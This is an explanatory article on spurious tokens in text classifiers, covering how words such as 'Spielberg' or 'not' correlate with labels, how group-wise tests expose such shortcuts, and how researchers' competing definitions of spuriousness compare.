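# Spurious tokens in text classification: how models come to rely on words that correlate with labels but do not cause them

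## Text classifiers and the words they depend on

A text classifier is a program that assigns text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Developers train it on texts that people have already labelled, and it learns to rely on whatever patterns of wording help it reproduce those labels. Some of these patterns have little to do with the task. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a toy training set of four sentences and a single test sentence.

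| Use | Text | Correct label | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The performances were excellent. | positive | positive |
| Training | strong and exquisite performances. | positive | positive |
| Training | The leads deliver stunning performances | positive | positive |
| Training | The movie was horrible. | negative | negative |
| Test | lackluster performances. | negative | positive |

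"Performances" occurs in all three positive sentences and not in the negative one, so a classifier can get every training label right by checking only for that word. The same check gives the wrong answer on "lackluster performances". Chew and colleagues call "performances" a spurious token. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a spurious token correlates with the label in the training data without determining it. "Excellent" is a genuine token because it helps determine whether a review is favourable. Researchers have several competing definitions of the boundary between spurious and genuine tokens. A shortcut is a decision rule, such as checking for "performances", that works on the training data by using a spurious feature instead of doing the intended task.

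### The three tasks

Most research on spurious tokens uses one of three classification tasks. The simplest is sentiment classification, where the labels are "positive" and "negative" and the texts are usually reviews of films, books or other products.

Toxicity detection classifies online comments. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, count a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. They released the Civil Comments data, which contains nearly two million human-labelled comments. For 450,000 of these, annotators also recorded which identity groups are mentioned. Several people rate each comment, and its toxicity score is the fraction who found it toxic. Later researchers usually turn that score into a yes-or-no label with a cut-off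 at one half. The typical spurious tokens are the names of groups that people often attack online, such as "gay" and "muslim". A classifier that associates these names with toxicity will flag harmless comments by or about members of those groups, so the error is also unfair to them.

In natural language inference (NLI), the label describes the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The premise entails that at least three people are on the dock. It is neutral towards the hypothesis that she sells the sticks to provide for her family, which may or may not be true. It contradicts the hypothesis that she is taking no money for them. In the large datasets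 for this task, negation words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" strongly indicate contradiction. These words affect what a hypothesis means, but they cannot determine its relation to a premise on their own. For example, a premise that describes an empty dock entails "nobody is on the dock".

### A classifier with visible weights

The easiest classifier to inspect is logistic regression over word counts. The program counts how often each word of its vocabulary occurs in the text and ignores the order of the words. It multiplies each count *x* by a weight *θ* for that word and adds up the results:

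s = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θᵥxᵥ

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here *V* is the size of the vocabulary. If the sum is above zero, the probability is above one half and the classifier labels the text "positive". Training finds the weights.

The word weights explain the error on "lackluster performances." Suppose that training on the four sentences gives "performances" a weight of 1.2. "Lackluster" occurs nowhere in the training set, so it has no weight and adds nothing. The sum is 1.2, so the probability of "positive" is 0.77. With more training data, "lackluster" would get a negative weight, and the label would then depend on which of the two weights was larger in magnitude.

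A spurious word can have a larger weight than a genuine one. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a classifier of this kind on 10,662 sentences from film reviews, half of them positive, and plotted eight words with large weights. Among the positive words, "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" look genuine, while "animated" and "Spielberg" look spurious. Steven Spielberg has directed many well-reviewed films, but his name does not make a review favourable. Among the negative words, "boring" and "failure" look genuine, while "heavy" and "Seagal", the surname of an actor known mostly for martial-arts films, look spurious. "Seagal" has a weight of larger magnitude than "failure", so the actor's name is stronger evidence of a bad review for this classifier.

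Spurious words like these names are common among the heavily weighted words. In the same film-review data, 366 words had weights above the cut-off of 1.0 in magnitude. Wang and Culotta had annotators sort 264 such words by hand, and 90 of them, about a third, were spurious. In reviews from Amazon's Kindle store, spurious words outnumbered genuine ones by 119 to 100. Both collections are small and consist of single sentences, so a word can get a large weight from few occurrences. Some of the spurious positive words appear in about 20 positive texts and only a few negative ones. The proportions might well differ in a larger collection of longer texts.

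### Pretrained models and fine-tuning

Most work on spurious tokens since 2018 concerns a different design, a pretrained language model with a classification head. The standard example is Google's BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), and many experiments use it or its close relative RoBERTa.

Developers build such a classifier in two stages. The first, pretraining, needs no labels. BERT's developers took about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia, selected 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and adjusted the model's parameters until it could predict the originals from the surrounding text. They also trained it to recognise whether one sentence follows another. The resulting network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token's context. For example, "performances" gets a different vector after "lackluster" than after "stunning".

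The second stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of one task. The developer adds a classification head, a small final layer that converts a single vector representing the whole text into a score for each label. In the smaller version of BERT this vector has 768 numbers, so a head for two labels adds only 1,536 weights to the existing 110 million parameters. Standard fine-tuning updates both the new weights and the existing ones. It takes little computation. Starting from the pretrained model, anyone with one of Google's specialised processors can replicate Devlin and colleagues' published results in at most an hour.

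Because such a model represents words in context, it could in principle treat "lackluster performances" as criticism even though "performances" usually accompanies praise. Whether it does depends on what it learns in fine-tuning. The network has no single weight for "performances", so researchers have to infer the model's reliance on a word from its predictions or internal vectors.

BERT is small and old by 2026 standards, but classifiers like it are still a sensible choice for sorting texts into fixed categories. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compares them with prompted large language models on four benchmarks of sentiment and topic classification. Prompting was less accurate or only slightly more accurate, and at scale it cost up to about a hundred times as much.

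Word-count classifiers and fine-tuned models normally get their parameters by the same principle, empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given *n* training texts *x* with labels *y*, ERM chooses the classifier *f* that makes the average loss as small as possible:

average loss = (1/n) · [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

The loss ℓ measures how badly a prediction misses the correct label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to that label. In the example above, a probability of 0.77 for "positive" gives a loss of 0.26 if the review is positive and 1.46 if it is negative.

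The formula contains only predictions and labels, so two classifiers that make the same predictions on the training texts have the same loss, even if one responds to words of praise and the other to "performances". ERM also assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, as Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) explain in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. Under this assumption, any correlation that lowers the training loss remains useful at test time, unless it is a fluke of a small sample. But if the distribution changes, a spurious correlation can disappear, making the classifier less accurate.

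### Why an ordinary test misses the fault

Developers usually test a classifier by splitting the labelled data at random, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the held-out part. This shows whether the classifier has merely memorised its training examples. But the random split gives both parts the same correlations between words and labels.

In SST-2, a widely used collection of film-review sentences, Chew and colleagues found that 92% of the sentences containing "Spielberg" are positive. A random split leaves roughly that share in both the training and test sets. A classifier that labels every sentence containing the name positive will therefore be right on about 92% of the test sentences that contain it, and its developer will see a good score and no sign that the classifier relies on the name.

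Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the general point with an image classifier. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules fit the original images: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Researchers cannot tell which of these rules a network uses from its accuracy on images from the same source.

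An in-distribution test uses data from the training distribution. To expose a shortcut, researchers need out-of-distribution data, which come from a different population of texts, in this case one where the spurious correlation is absent or reversed. The correlation can also change on its own. Wang and Culotta point out that if Spielberg makes a bad film, the classifier may label its hostile reviews positive because they contain his name.

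Researchers more often create the change themselves. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted an artificial cue into texts so that it agreed with the label 70% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other, then tested on texts where it always disagreed. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted one real actor's name in some positive film reviews and another's in some negative ones. They tested each review in three versions: with its original actor, the "positive" actor and the "negative" actor. Since the rest of the review stays the same, any difference in accuracy between the versions must come from the name. This is stronger evidence than a low score on a new collection of reviews, which may differ from the old one in many other ways.

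### Majority and minority groups

Researchers can also detect the fault with an existing test set by scoring groups of sentences separately instead of averaging over the whole set. Wang and Culotta divide the affected test sentences into two groups. In the majority group, the spurious token points to the right label, as in a positive sentence with "Spielberg" or a negative one with "Seagal". In the minority group, it points to the wrong label, as in a negative sentence with "Spielberg". The majority group is larger because the token correlates with the label.

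At the SST-2 rate, 100 sentences that mention Spielberg include 92 positive ones (the majority group) and 8 negative ones (the minority group). A classifier that relies on the name labels all 100 positive and gets the 8 negative ones wrong. If only one sentence in a thousand mentions Spielberg and the classifier makes no other mistakes, it makes 8 errors in a test set of 100,000 sentences. Its average accuracy is then 99.99%, but its accuracy on negative sentences about Spielberg is zero.

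*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses a finer division, with one group for every combination of label and spurious attribute. For "Spielberg" this gives four groups, since a sentence may be positive or negative and may or may not contain the name. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group. In the paper's version of MultiNLI, a large NLI dataset, three labels and the presence or absence of a negation word make six groups. The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, or 0.7%. If test data have similar proportions, a classifier could misclassify every example in that group and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

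For toxicity, *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, uses 16 groups, which combine eight demographic identities with the two labels. Average and worst-group accuracy can differ widely on these data. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a BERT classifier trained by ERM averaged 92.6% and reached 59.0% on its worst group. Such a large gap suggests that the classifier may be using identity words, though a group can also have low accuracy because its examples are hard for other reasons. Worst-group accuracy also covers only attributes that someone has thought to mark in the data, so dividing a test set by the presence of "Spielberg" gives no information about "Seagal".

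## What separates a spurious token from a genuine one

Before researchers measure a classifier's accuracy on negative sentences about Spielberg, they have to decide that the classifier should not use his name. That decision is easy for a director's name but harder for "not", which often reverses the meaning of a sentence. Some researchers think that even "amazing" should not count by itself as evidence of a good review. Current definitions of a spurious token classify these three words differently.

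Statisticians call a correlation spurious if two things vary together but neither causes the other, whether by coincidence or because a third thing influences both. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the term this way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. Researchers more often called a correlation spurious because it does not hold in new data (126 papers), because the feature is irrelevant to the task (104), because relying on it does harm (80), or because a person would not use it (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons, and many defined the term loosely.

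### Swapping one word

Wang and Culotta call the link between a word and a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in choosing the label. This definition is counterfactual because it depends on what would happen if only that word in the sentence were changed. If the correct label would probably change too, the word is genuine.

Real data sometimes contain close approximations to such a pair. In the film reviews Wang and Culotta studied, a positive sentence contains "it's refreshing to see a movie that" and a negative one contains "it's rare to see a movie that", which suggests that "refreshing" makes a difference. Another positive sentence contains "smoothly under the direction of spielberg", and its closest match, "it works under the direction of kevin", is also positive despite the different name.

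By this definition, "Spielberg" is spurious and "amazing" is genuine, since replacing "amazing" with "tedious" in "an amazing film" reverses the verdict. "Not" is harder to classify. Deleting it from "this is not a good film" makes a negative review positive, but deleting it from "this is not a bad film" makes a positive review negative. Wang and Culotta class the link between a word and a label as either spurious or genuine, which cannot fully describe a word like "not" that affects the label but favours neither one.

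In practice, people use their knowledge of the language to judge whether a token is spurious or genuine. Wang and Culotta's two annotators agreed on about 96% of the words, and most of their disagreements came from slang and abbreviations. This agreement is high, but annotators who share a convention will agree even where it is debatable.

It is also not always clear what "all else being equal" requires. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, give the example of converting a text from American to British English. "Colors" should clearly become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether one regards the text's subject matter as a consequence of where its writer lives. It would be harder still, even for a fluent writer, to turn a book review into a restaurant review without changing anything else. Few such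 edits change as little else as replacing one director's name with another, which is partly why "Spielberg" is such a popular example.

### Whether the correlation holds elsewhere

A second way to define spuriousness is to compare two populations of texts. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) compare the training distribution, *D*, with an ideal target distribution, *D\**, which represents the task developers want the model to learn. A feature is an artifact, their term for a spurious feature, if it correlates with the label in *D* but not in *D\**. It is usually impossible to sample from *D\** directly, so they suggest approximating it by imagining well-trained annotators who label texts from the same source as the eventual test texts.

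Under this definition, the status of "Spielberg" depends on *D\**. If the target population contains as many hostile as favourable reviews of his films, the name is an artifact. If a company only wants to sort more reviews from the same site and years, the name may keep its 92% association with praise, in which case it is not an artifact. "Amazing" goes with praise in almost any natural collection of reviews, so it is genuine. The status of "not" depends on the source of the text. In NLI data written by crowdworkers, negation words correlate with contradiction, but Feder and colleagues note that the correlation is absent from text people produce under more natural conditions.

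The weak point is the choice of *D\**. Bell and Wang found in their survey that researchers who define spuriousness as a failure to generalise rarely specify which populations they mean. These researchers cannot mean every possible population, because any correlation fails in some possible population. Even "amazing" would then be spurious, because its correlation with positive labels would fail among reviewers who mostly use it sarcastically.

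In Feder and colleagues' account, a spurious correlation needs some factor that is informative, in the training data, about both the text and the label, but whose relation to the label need not hold in general. Their example is a classifier that detects a medical condition from the patient records of several hospitals, which differ in how common the condition is and in how their staff write. A hospital with many cases may open every record with the same boilerplate. The boilerplate then predicts the diagnosis in the pooled data, although it cannot distinguish that hospital's patients who have the condition from those who do not. For "Spielberg", the factor is the director. He determines whether the name appears, and his past success makes praise more likely but does not guarantee that his next film will be good.

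A correlation can change between populations without being spurious. "Boring" might deserve a larger negative weight in book reviews than in reviews of kitchen appliances, but Feder and colleagues still count it as genuine because it bears directly on the label. Bell and Wang give an example of a correlation that is reliable but not causal. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Changing the tide would not brighten the sky, so the correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, but a model could still predict the tides reasonably well from the brightness of the night.

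"Not causal" and "not reliable" are different properties, but Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, explains why they should usually coincide in language. How often people mention or praise a topic varies a great deal between sources, while the meanings of words are much more stable. A correlation that rests only on frequencies is therefore more likely to break than one that rests on meaning, though some names and topics may keep their associations for decades.

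### How much a word reveals about the label

Both of these definitions require information that a labelled dataset does not contain, either about unwritten sentences or about another population. Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, propose a definition that a computer can apply to the training data alone. It uses conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the label remains once one knows that the text contains token *t*:

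H(y | t) = − Σ P(y | t) · log₂ P(y | t)

The sum runs over the labels. With two labels, the entropy is 1 bit if texts containing the token are evenly split between them and 0 if they all have the same label. Under this definition, a set of tokens is spurious if each has much lower entropy than every token outside the set.

"Spielberg", at 92% positive, has an entropy of 0.40 bits. Suppose 95% of the sentences containing "amazing" are positive, which gives it an entropy of 0.29 bits. Then a set that includes "Spielberg" but not "amazing" fails the definition, because a token outside the set has lower entropy than one inside it. If "not" occurs about equally often in praise and in criticism, its entropy is near 1 bit, and the definition does not count it as spurious, however badly the classifier handles it.

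The formula therefore measures only the strength of a correlation, so it cannot distinguish a genuine word from a spurious one that correlates equally strongly with a label. Mateos Salles and colleagues acknowledge that some token-label correlations are semantically meaningful, and they offer the definition as a first step. It is adequate for their experiments because they insert meaningless tokens, such as dates, into the training texts and so already know which tokens are spurious. Elsewhere it can at best produce a shortlist for a person to check. Even that requires a minimum number of occurrences per word, since a word that occurs only once always has an entropy of zero.

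Ravuru and Srivastava also start from correlation alone. They count an attribute *a* as spuriously correlated with a label *y* whenever P(y | a) differs from P(y). "Amazing" meets this condition as easily as "Spielberg" does. They keep genuine words out of their results by first prompting a language model to propose patterns that are not logically necessary for the task. Relevance is therefore judged at the prompting step, before they use the formula to check whether a proposed pattern correlates with a label.

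Their definition does usefully separate a property of the data from a property of the model. In MultiNLI, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high for examples with "never" as for examples without it. That association exists in the dataset, but a particular classifier trained on it may not use the word, in which case the spurious token is harmless in that model.

### The case against every single word

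Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a language-understanding task every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. This makes "amazing" spurious along with "Spielberg", a result they accept but most researchers would take as a sign that the definition is wrong.

Their definition treats a text as a list of yes-or-no features, with *xᵢ* = 1 if word *i* is present. A task with two labels is a competency problem if

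P(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word i

With three labels, as in NLI, the probability would be one third. No word on its own may give any information about the label, so all the information must lie in how words combine. Four equally common reviews are enough to show that this is possible:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| It was amazing. | positive |
| It wasn't amazing. | negative |
| It was disappointing. | negative |
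| It wasn't disappointing. | positive |

"Amazing", "disappointing", "was" and "wasn't" each occur in one positive and one negative review. Each word alone therefore predicts the label no better than chance, but a reader can always get the label right from the whole sentence.

The argument for the definition starts from the premise that a competent speaker would not judge a review by the word "amazing" alone, since it can appear under negation, in sarcasm or in a metaphor. In ordinary film reviews, the word does correlate with praise. Gardner and colleagues attribute this to how often reviewers choose the word in each kind of review, and they think a model that exploits the correlation has learned reviewers' habits instead of how words combine into meaning. Testing whether a model can combine words this way requires removing the single-word clues that would let it succeed without that ability.

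Many researchers already reason this way about NLI. They find it suspicious if a single word in a hypothesis, such as "cat", "sleeping" or "not", predicts the label. Gardner and colleagues extend this suspicion to sentiment and to weak correlations. In SNLI, an earlier NLI dataset, they found statistically significant deviations for ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which lean towards neutral, and "there" and "near", which lean towards entailment.

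All three test words are spurious under this definition wherever they correlate with a label. But Gardner and colleagues note that the correlation of "amazing" with praise is useful if the goal is to sort film reviews accurately. It is misleading only if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. The definition is therefore a standard for tests of understanding and a poor guide for sorting reviews.

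It is also hard to meet, because people who write or select examples favour some words for some labels. Gardner and colleagues use a model of biased sampling to show that more data from the same source will not fix this. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) discusses the difficulty of balancing data by hand. Evening out the labels for one feature may also skew them for another.

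### Uninformative and irrelevant words

Eisenstein replies to Gardner and colleagues by distinguishing two properties a word can have. A word is uninformative if knowing it is present does not change the probability of any label. The label is counterfactually invariant to a word if replacing the word, in any given text, never changes the correct label. The first property concerns frequencies in a collection, while the second concerns the effect of an edit and so requires causal assumptions to establish. Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show that neither property implies the other.

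Every sentence of the grammar has three parts: a food, a linking verb that may be negated, and an adjective phrase. An example is "the pizza / turned out to be / crispy and delicious". The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective phrase, so replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes it. But the reviewers may prefer pizza. Eisenstein expresses their preference with a number α between −1 and 1:

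P(pizza, positive) = P(sushi, negative) = (1 + α) / 4

P(pizza, negative) = P(sushi, positive) = (1 − α) / 4

If each sentence names the food it is about, the probability that a pizza sentence is positive is (1 + α) / 2. At α = 0 the word is uninformative. At α = 0.84 the probability is 92%, the same as for "Spielberg" in SST-2. The label is still invariant to the word, since eating something else would not have changed any individual reviewer's verdict. "Pizza" is informative but irrelevant, which makes this a classic spurious correlation. In another population α could be negative, and a classifier that had learned to associate "pizza" with positive labels would then make errors.

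The grammar has two more probabilities, β₊ and β₋, for the choice of verb and adjective. To express positive sentiment, reviewers use a plain verb and a positive adjective with probability β₊, and otherwise negate a negative adjective. To express negative sentiment, they use a plain verb and a negative adjective with probability β₋, and otherwise negate a positive one.

Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, β₊ is 0.95, and β₋ is 0.8. For simplicity, there is only one adjective of each kind.

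| Sentiment | Plain verb | Negated verb |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | "was amazing" (95) | "wasn't disappointing" (5) |
| Negative | "was disappointing" (80) | "wasn't amazing" (20) |

"Amazing" occurs in 115 sentences, and 95 of them (83%) are positive. A negated verb occurs in 25 sentences, and 20 of them (80%) are negative. Both words are informative, even without any error in data collection, because the writers negate praise more often than criticism. To make both words uninformative, β₊ and β₋ must each equal one half, so that writers negate half the time whichever sentiment they are expressing. This is true in the four-review example, but real writers do not do this, and a larger grammar would need many more such coincidences. Eisenstein concludes that natural data will almost never satisfy the competency condition.

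Even when β₊ and β₋ equal one half, changing "amazing" to "disappointing" still reverses the sentiment of any sentence, and so does adding or removing a negation. Both words are then uninformative but still fully relevant, so a simple count over a perfectly balanced dataset would not show their importance.

Eisenstein argues that a word must be informative about the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but that most informative words are not spurious. Efforts to clean up data should therefore focus on words that are informative even though the label is invariant to them, such as "pizza" and "Spielberg". This seems right for anyone who wants a reliable classifier. It does not refute Gardner and colleagues, who are concerned with testing understanding, because a test can still be too easy if a model can get the answer from "amazing" alone.

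Invariance can also be a property of a classifier. The correct sentiment of a review never depends on the film's director, and developers would like the classifier's predictions not to depend on the director either. They cannot try every possible edit, but they can check for statistical patterns that an invariant classifier should produce. These patterns depend on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. In content moderation, the text causes the label, because people read a comment and then judge it. Feder and colleagues explain that an invariant classifier's predictions should then be independent of the spurious factor. In the hospital example, the label comes first, because the diagnosis shapes what the physician writes. A hospital with more cases should get more positive predictions, so predictions should be independent of the hospital only among patients with the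 same true diagnosis. A classifier can pass either check without being invariant.

The direction of causation between text and label is not always obvious. Eisenstein observes that a reviewer may have had a verdict in mind before writing, which would make the text an effect of the label, whereas an annotator chooses the label by reading the text. Grunenwald and colleagues had to decide the direction for each of their datasets. They treat the topic of a news article as an effect of its text, but the genre of a film as a cause of the wording of its plot description.

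In the toy grammar, "amazing" and "not" are both informative under realistic frequencies, and the sentiment is sensitive to both, so neither property separates them. Yet researchers worry much more about models that associate "not" with a label than about those that do so with "amazing". Eisenstein says that singling out negation requires some further principle. One possibility he suggests is to prefer that each word directly inform only a few tasks. This would count against "not", which is useful in almost every task, rather than "amazing", which is about sentiment.

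### Necessary words and sufficient words

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish spurious words from genuine ones by their causal relation to the label. They begin with a structural causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which. In this model, the words of a text, *X₁* to *Xₙ*, share a cause *C*, such as the writer, and each word may also influence the label *Y*.

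In this model, a word can become associated with a label through the common cause or through a direct effect. If search engines tend to return positive reviews of famous films, "Titanic" will appear with positive labels without affecting them. The word "not" has a direct effect when it reverses the meaning of an adjective. Both can operate at once, as with "not" in NLI data. The word helps to produce contradictions, and crowdworkers also tend to write contradictions by negating the premise, which makes the correlation stronger than the word's meaning alone would.

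To measure the direct effect, Joshi and colleagues borrow two quantities from the theory of causation. Let *Y*(…) stand for the label that a text would have after an edit. The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) of word *xᵢ* for label *y* are

PN = P( Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Y = y )

PS = P( Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, Y ≠ y )

The probability of necessity (PN) is how often the label changes when, in texts that have both the word and the label, the word is replaced with a random alternative that fits the context. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is how often the label appears when the word is added to texts that have neither the word nor the label. Both are averages over contexts, so some sentences will be exceptions.

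"Titanic" has a probability of necessity (PN) and a probability of sufficiency (PS) of about zero for positive sentiment. Replacing it with "Ip Man", another film title, does not change a review's sentiment, and adding it to a negative review does not make the review positive. An exception would be a review that praises a film by comparing it with "Titanic". Joshi and colleagues call words like "Titanic" and "Spielberg" irrelevant features.

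"Not" has a high PN. In their example, the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" is contradicted by the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". If "not" is blanked out, a reader can't tell what the label should be. They estimated PN for such words by having RoBERTa fill in a replacement and then labelling the new examples themselves. The estimate was 0.8 for negation words and 0 for a pair of exclamation marks. It rests on only 20 examples, which is enough to tell the two apart but not to give a precise value.

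They did not estimate PS in the same way, and based the claim that "not" is insufficient on reasoning about examples. The claim is convincing for NLI. If a hypothesis is neutral because the premise does not address it, adding "not" will usually leave it neutral. The claim is weaker for very short reviews, since adding "not" to "this is a good film" does produce a negative review.

Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a word as 1 − PS. Under a strict reading, nearly every word is spurious to some degree. Replacing "dull" with "amazing" makes "a dull film" favourable, but "an amazing waste of time" is no more favourable than "a waste of time". They recognise this problem and suggest treating a feature as genuine in practice if its PS is high. The strict version is close to Gardner and colleagues' position, but it is based on edits instead of frequencies. The practical version replaces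 the sharp boundary with a scale, on which "amazing" is much nearer the genuine end than "Titanic".

### Making a model ignore a word

The difference between an irrelevant word and a necessary one matters most when developers try to stop a model from depending on a particular word. A classifier should ignore "Titanic" or "Spielberg", and a simple test is to replace the name and check that the prediction stays the same. Applying that test to "not" would penalise a good classifier, because replacing "not" should change the prediction.

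One of Joshi and colleagues' artificial tasks shows how much accuracy a model can lose by ignoring a necessary feature. The input is a sequence of ten symbols. In the first version, the label is 1 if the first two symbols are identical, and the symbol 2 is irrelevant. In the second version, the presence of a 2 reverses the label. If half the sequences contain a 2, regardless of how they begin, a model that ignores the 2 can be perfectly accurate in the first version but no better than chance in the second.

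They found a similar pattern in real NLI data with RoBERTa. For the irrelevant feature, they added "!!" to the end of some hypotheses, mostly neutral ones. For the necessary feature, they used lexical overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise, which correlates with entailment. They then repeatedly removed from the model's internal vectors whatever information a simple classifier could use to detect the feature. Erasing "!!" barely changed accuracy. Erasing overlap sharply lowered accuracy on the examples where overlap points to the wrong label, which are the ones erasure is meant to help. When they erased negation, accuracy held up for longer and then fell suddenly.

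Balancing the data is a milder intervention, but it also fails to make a model's accuracy independent of a necessary feature. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on high-overlap examples, with all labels equally common, and tested it on low-overlap ones. It did poorly, especially on entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in training. The two groups require different knowledge. A high-overlap example may only require knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while a low-overlap one may require knowing that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place. In the corresponding experiment with "!!", accuracy was about the same in both groups.

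Much of the theory of counterfactual invariance does not cover words like "not", which have a real but partial effect on the label. Veitch and colleagues introduced the idea to text classification in 2021. Joshi and colleagues point out that that paper's main results assume what it calls "purely spurious" correlations, in which the feature has no effect on the label. "Spielberg" fits that assumption, but Joshi and colleagues argue that features with a partial effect are more common in language tasks.

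For a word like "not", it is clearer to call the rule spurious than the word. "Not" is a genuine token in the sense that changing it can change the correct answer, but the rule "predict contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains 'not'" is a shortcut. Training should then teach the model to read "not" in context, which is harder than making it ignore the word.

### The task and the target population

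The main definitions treat the three words as follows.

| Definition | "Spielberg" | "amazing" | "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual (Wang and Culotta) | spurious | genuine | affects the label, but favours neither one |
| Distributional (Pezeshkpour and colleagues) | spurious if the target data lack the correlation | genuine in most collections of reviews | depends on how people use negation in the target data |
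| Low entropy (Mateos Salles and colleagues) | spurious | spurious | spurious only if it strongly favours one label |
| Competency (Gardner and colleagues) | spurious | spurious | spurious if it correlates with a label |
| Necessity and sufficiency (Joshi and colleagues) | irrelevant | sufficient in many contexts | necessary but insufficient |

The definitions largely agree about "Spielberg", though the distributional definition attaches a condition. The disagreement over "amazing" is mostly about purpose, since the word is useful for sorting reviews but there is a reason to remove it when testing understanding. The disagreement over "not" is about whether a word can be genuine if it has an effect only in combination with other words.

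Whether a token is spurious can depend on the classifier's purpose. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on a sample of IMDb film reviews and tested it on 100 that contained a numerical rating such as "8/10". When they inverted the ratings, so that a 1 became a 9, the prediction changed for 34% of these reviews. They treat the rating as an artifact because they assume the task is to infer sentiment from prose that does not state the answer. For a company that only wants to know whether customers were pleased, the rating may be the best evidence in the review. Likewise, a director's name is irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, but it is reasonable evidence for predicting how critics will receive a film that nobody has reviewed yet.

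Whether a token is spurious also depends on the target population, and this criterion does not always agree with the counterfactual test. Suppose most comments mentioning "muslim" on some forum are toxic and will remain so for years. The correlation is then not spurious on that forum by the distributional definition, and a classifier that uses it may even gain accuracy. The word is still spurious by the counterfactual definition, because replacing it with the name of another religion does not make a polite comment rude. The 80 papers in Bell and Wang's survey also object to this sort of correlation because of the harm it does.

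Eisenstein argues that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task. That knowledge can be partial. Nobody has a complete causal model of English, but most people would accept that replacing one actor's name with another's should not change a film review's sentiment. That assumption gives us a set of words to test and an edit to test them with. We cannot derive it from a dataset alone, because "Spielberg" and "amazing" can have identical counts under each label.

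## How words come to correlate with labels in a dataset

Word counts show how often "Spielberg" or "amazing" occurs under each label, but not why. Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three processes that can link a word to a label even if the word has no effect on the label. Their terms come from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021). In the diagrams below, arrows run from cause to effect, and the "trait" is a property of the text, such as tone or genre, that shows up in its words.

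| Process | Diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label-generated feature | label → trait → word | A crowdworker has to write a contradiction, so she negates the premise and uses "nobody". |
| Confounding | label ← common cause → trait → word | Books get more praise than other products, and their buyers cast more "helpful" votes, so "wonderful" predicts helpful votes. |
| Selection bias | label → inclusion in the dataset ← trait → word | A dataset includes horror films only if they are good, so "haunted" predicts a high rating. |

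Grunenwald and colleagues added an artificial cue to their training texts and used each text's label to determine the cue. In book reviews, they placed the word "moon" or "sun", one for each label, before common words such as "the" and "of".

In the confounding example, a classifier predicts whether shoppers found a review helpful, and the type of product is a common cause of praise and helpful votes. Book reviews tend to have both, so the classifier can learn to treat praise as a sign of helpfulness. Part of the correlation may have a different source. Veitch and colleagues note that an enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer, more detailed review, which really would be more helpful.

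Selection can create a correlation between two things that are unrelated in the full population. Suppose there are 100 horror films and 100 romantic comedies, half of each are good, and a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If 20 good horror films, no bad horror films, 40 good romantic comedies and 40 bad ones have enough reviews, then all the horror films in the dataset are good but only half the romantic comedies are. Cleaning up a dataset can have the same effect. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if developers delete all contradictions containing "no", the word will then indicate that an example is not a contradiction.

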